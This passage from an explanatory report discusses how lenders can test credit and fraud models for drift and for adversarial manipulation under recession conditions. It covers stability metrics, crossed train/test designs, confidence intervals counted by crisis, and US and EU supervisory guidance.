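Here qᵢ is the share of applicants in group i when the lender built the model, and pᵢ is the share now. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, each person gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's true risk has changed. If the share of people with more than two enquiries rose from 10% to 25%, the index would be 0.16, and lenders often investigate values above 0.1. Lenders can calculate the index without waiting for loan outcomes, so it gives an early warning,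 but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy or its resistance to attack.

Home Credit, a consumer lender, tried to reward stability directly in a public competition in 2024. Entrants built default models, and a student presentation at the Erdős Institute gives the formula for their scores:

score = mean weekly Gini + 88 · min(0, a) − 0.5 · s

- a is the slope of a straight line fitted to the weekly Gini values.
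- s is the standard deviation of the weekly values around that line.

The slope affects the score only if it is negative, but then the penalty is large. Suppose model A has a Gini of 0.52 every week, while model B's Gini declines steadily from 0.625 to 0.575 over a year, losing 0.001 a week. A scores 0.52. B has a mean of 0.60 but loses 0.088 for its slope, so it scores 0.512, lower than A, even though it ranks borrowers better every week.

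B's owner could win by making the model worse, because adding errors to the early weeks until B is level at 0.575 all year would raise its score to 0.575. According to a contestant's account in Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, entrants used similar tricks, altering their models' outputs on the test cases to cancel the slope penalty, and the organisers began working on a new measure.

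A falling Gini can mean that the model is out of date or that defaults have become harder for any model to predict. To tell these apart, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare the old model with one retrained on the later period:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, the ratio A(t, τ)/A(τ, τ) compares an old model with one retrained on current data. Suppose the Gini of a lender's model falls from 0.50 to 0.30 in a recession. If a model retrained on recession loans reaches only 0.32, the ratio is 0.94, and the main problem is that the loans have become harder to judge. If the retrained model reaches 0.48, the ratio is 0.63, and the old model is out of date. The ratio works better with Gini than with AUROC, because a useless model has a Gini of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so under AUROC it would still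 seem to have kept most of its accuracy.

One model's accuracy at recognizing the sitter's sex in a collection of US school portraits fell from 99% to 77% around 1970. That was still about 90% of the accuracy of retrained models, which must therefore have reached about 86%. Harder pictures thus account for roughly 13 of the 22 percentage points lost, and the model being out of date accounts for the other nine.

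Iovine and colleagues also define a stability horizon, the longest time after training at which the ratio is still above a chosen tolerance. For satellite images and a tolerance of 60%, one model's horizon averaged 5.1 years. The definition could mislead in lending because it depends only on the last acceptable period, regardless of earlier failures. A model whose ratio fell below the tolerance in a recession and recovered afterwards would still get a long horizon.

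A tester could add an attacker to these measures by attacking the old and the retrained model in the same way, but the published tests use only images and include no attacks. The measures also require enough outcomes from the later period to train a model, which few lenders would have for a short crisis.

Historical tests can also let future data leak into training. A live benchmark prevents this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored eight large pretrained forecasting models this way for about a month in mid-2026. Four of the benchmark's 17 data streams come from finance, but the results cover only the ten streams with complete data. Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 had led three static benchmarks, but on the live data they took the bottom three places on a measure that scores the whole range of outcomes a model predicts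 as likely.

Wen and colleagues attribute this reversal mainly to drift, but other results in the same study make that doubtful. The same three models ranked in the top three on the error of the central forecast. In weekly rankings for weeks 27 to 30 of the year, they again ranked near the top, even on the measure where they had done worst. A model's rank in one month is therefore weak evidence of how it handles change, and the same is probably true of a robustness ranking from one stressed month.

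### Separating the model, the data and the attack

Baviskar tested each model only on loans from its own regime. Separating the effect of the model from that of the data requires a crossed design, in which both models are tested on loans from both regimes, with and without an attack. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a financial model. The design described here combines published parts: Baviskar's split by regime, the money budgets of Kireev and colleagues, the updated detectors of McFadden and colleagues, and a grid of training and test periods.

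The grid comes from *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), which trained image and text models on all data up to each period and tested every model on every period. On school portraits, the convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, were the most accurate in their own period. The best reached about 93% but lost about 14 points on later years. The simplest network lost only seven points but was still the worse choice, because its accuracy on later years was 62%, compared with 79% for the convolutional networks. The study did not include attacks on the models. Each model also trained on all earlier data, so every model built after a given event had that event in its training data. Separating the effects of calm and stressed periods requires separate training sets.

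The quantity of interest is the interaction between attack and stress:

interaction = (error in stress with attack − error in stress without attack) − (error in calm with attack − error in calm without attack)

It is positive if the attack adds more errors in stress than in calm. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers, using the share of defaulters the model misses as the error.

| Model trained on | Tested on | Missed, no attack | Missed under attack | Added by the attack |
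|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm loans | Calm loans | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Calm loans | Stress loans | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Stress loans | Calm loans | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Stress loans | Stress loans | 26% | 36% | 10 points |

The interaction is 12 − 6 = 6 points for the model trained on calm loans and 10 − 8 = 2 points for the model trained on stress loans. A comparison like Baviskar's would use only the first and last rows and give a difference of 4 points, which matches neither interaction.

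Those 4 points combine the effects of changing the data and changing the model. Moving the calm model from calm loans to stress loans adds 6 points, and then replacing it with the stress model subtracts 2. In the opposite order, replacing the model on calm loans adds 2 points, and moving to stress loans adds another 2. Averaged over both orders, the change of data accounts for all 4 points.

The second row, which is closest to a lender's position at the start of a downturn, has the highest share of missed defaulters, with or without an attack.

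The comparison is fair only if the two models differ only in the period their training loans come from. They need equal numbers of loans and defaults, the same fields (all known when the applicant applies), and several training runs each. The tester should set each model's threshold in advance, for example so that it refuses 15% of good borrowers on loans from its own training period that were not used for training. The tester should also report the share of good borrowers each model refuses in the test, since a model can catch more defaulters by refusing more people.

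In the third row, if all the calm loans came before the crisis, the stress model is tested on loans that predate its training data. That is acceptable for finding causes, but it does not estimate how well the model would perform in use. Calm loans from after the crisis would serve both purposes.

A model can show a small interaction and still perform poorly, because if it catches almost no one under stress, there are few correct detections for an attack to reverse. Testers should therefore publish all eight error rates.

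### Counting crises instead of loans

Suppose that the interaction of 6 points came from 3,000 defaulters in each regime. If every loan were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4.6 to 7.4 points. But borrowers who take out loans in the same month face the same economy and the same lending rules, so their outcomes and scores tend to move together. The usual correction is

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

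where n is the number of loans, m is the number per month and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two loans from the same month. With 100 defaulters a month for 30 months and a correlation of only 0.02, the 3,000 defaulters provide as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

To allow for this, the tester can resample whole months of loans. A computer draws months at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the interaction using all the loans from each month drawn. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Resampling single loans would treat each month's economy as fixed and make the result look too certain.

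Neighbouring months also resemble each other, and a lender preparing for the next crisis cares about differences between crises, so the right unit of analysis is the whole episode. Suppose a tester has three episodes of stress, with interactions of 2, 6 and 10 points. The mean is 6 and its standard error is 2.3. With only three values, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 16 points, no matter how many loans each episode contains. Resampling the episodes helps little, because drawing three from three with replacement gives only ten distinct samples.

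The United States has had three recessions since 2000. If economic stress had no effect, attacks would still do more damage than usual in all three one time in eight by chance. Retraining the model with new random seeds does not strengthen this evidence, because it adds no recessions.

Mortgage data show how much two crises can differ. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, taking economic conditions into account raised AUROC on Fannie Mae loans only a quarter to a third as much in the pandemic as in the 2008 crisis. On Freddie Mac loans, the method beat only one of its two comparison models in the pandemic. Many borrowers could pause their payments during the pandemic, which distorted the default records. The effect of an attack could vary just as much between crises, and testing on data from only one would not reveal this.

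Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both publish loan records that cover the housing boom, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. These records seem to be the best public data for a crossed test, but they include only two periods of stress, and the two were very different.

### Budgets in money and an attacker who adapts

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has the same means in calm and stress. To check this separately, a tester can set the budget in money and run the stress tests twice:

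1. List the fields that an applicant can falsify and find the price of each change in each period.
2. Attack the model in calm and in stress with the same sum, adjusted for inflation, at calm-period prices.
3. Attack it again in stress, at stress-period prices and with a budget that reflects what a successful fraud would then earn.

Steps 2 and 3 separate the effect of a weaker model from that of a stronger attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attack raises the rate of missed defaults by 6 points in calm conditions and 12 in stress at the same prices, but by 15 in stress once forged payslips become cheaper. The change in the data accounts for 6 of the 9 extra points, and the cheaper forgeries account for 3. Prices for fraud are hard to find, so the tester should repeat the calculation with lower prices.

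Tests should also let the attacker respond to updates. A test can run two attacks on the updated model, one designed for the old model and one designed for the updated one. The difference in their success rates measures what the attacker gains by adapting. In a third attack, the attacker starts with knowledge of the old model and can submit only a limited number of applications to the updated one, which is closer to a real fraudster's position.

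McFadden and colleagues had an attacker practise on one malware detector before attacking another of the same design. When the two detectors had trained on data from different periods, about a year apart at most, the attacker's learned strategy succeeded 96.6% of the time, the same as when the periods matched. Altered apps prepared in advance, which could not be adjusted when the detector rejected them, succeeded 59.4% of the time in both cases. If fraud detectors behave similarly, a test that only replays old frauds on the updated model will understate the danger.

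### What supervisors require

For 15 years, the main US rules on testing banks' models were in SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. It encouraged banks to check how small changes in the inputs affect a model's output and to try extreme values. This is close to a robustness test, except that nobody chooses the changes to do harm.

US bank regulators replaced that letter on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions tests on data outside the training period and recommends monitoring whether a model still performs well when clients, products or market conditions change. Its sections on testing, validation and monitoring do not mention adversarial inputs or repeat the older advice about small changes and extreme values.

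The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It applies to ordinary machine-learning models for credit and fraud but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover trading agents built on language models.

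The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, which could lead to more specific advice.

In the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, large banks must show that they would have enough capital after a hypothetical severe recession. The scenario covers variables such as unemployment and house prices, but not applicants or fraudsters who respond by manipulating the banks' models. In 2024, the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from a successful cyberattack. That exercise included an attacker, but it tested the recovery of the banks' systems, not the accuracy of their credit models in a recession.

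The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring adversarial tests. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud do not, so payment-fraud models are exempt even though they probably face the most determined attackers. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

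Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a particular test, attack budget or set of economic conditions. A provider could therefore argue that one static test is enough, though a supervisor could reply that a model whose resistance to attack collapses in a recession is not robust throughout its use. It is also unclear how far the article covers ordinary lies by applicants, because its security rules concern unauthorized third parties and applicants are entitled to submit applications.

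None of these rules explicitly requires a bank to test its models against attacks under stressed economic conditions. The US guidance and the AI Act allow such a test, and a bank could include it in its normal validation.

### Whether the extra tests are worth their cost

The value of a stress-period test depends on the size of the lender. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications in a recession year, 10% of the applicants would default, and a tenth of those defaulters cheat. With the invented rates from the crossed design, a calm-period test would predict 6 extra bad loans from cheating, but the actual number would be 12. At a loss of $10,000 per loan, a stress-period test would reveal $60,000 in unexpected losses. A full crossed design could easily cost more than that in staff time. For a lender 100 times as large, the unexpected losses would be $6 million.

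The lender gains this only if it acts on the result, which may be too uncertain to act on. With one or two crises in the data, the interval for the interaction will usually include zero. Baviskar's flawed study is the only direct evidence that stress makes attacks on credit models worse. Checking a random sample of incomes might reduce losses more for the same money, since it works in any economy and against any kind of model. If supervisors required a single robustness score, banks might also improve the score without improving the model, as the Home Credit entrants did.

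A lender that tests only in good years has no estimate for a downturn, when each missed default also tends to cost more because collateral is worth less. The malware results suggest that ordinary retraining can remove protection the firm already has without the firm noticing. Much of the testing uses records that lenders already keep.

The procedures also vary widely in how much work they take. A bank that already attacks its models can sort the results by quarter with almost no extra work, and repeating the attack after each retraining requires little more than computer time. Pricing every false statement and training separate models for calm and stressed periods take much more work. The new US guidance recommends matching the rigour of testing to a model's importance, and on that principle the full design makes sense mainly for large loan portfolios with records from at least one recession.
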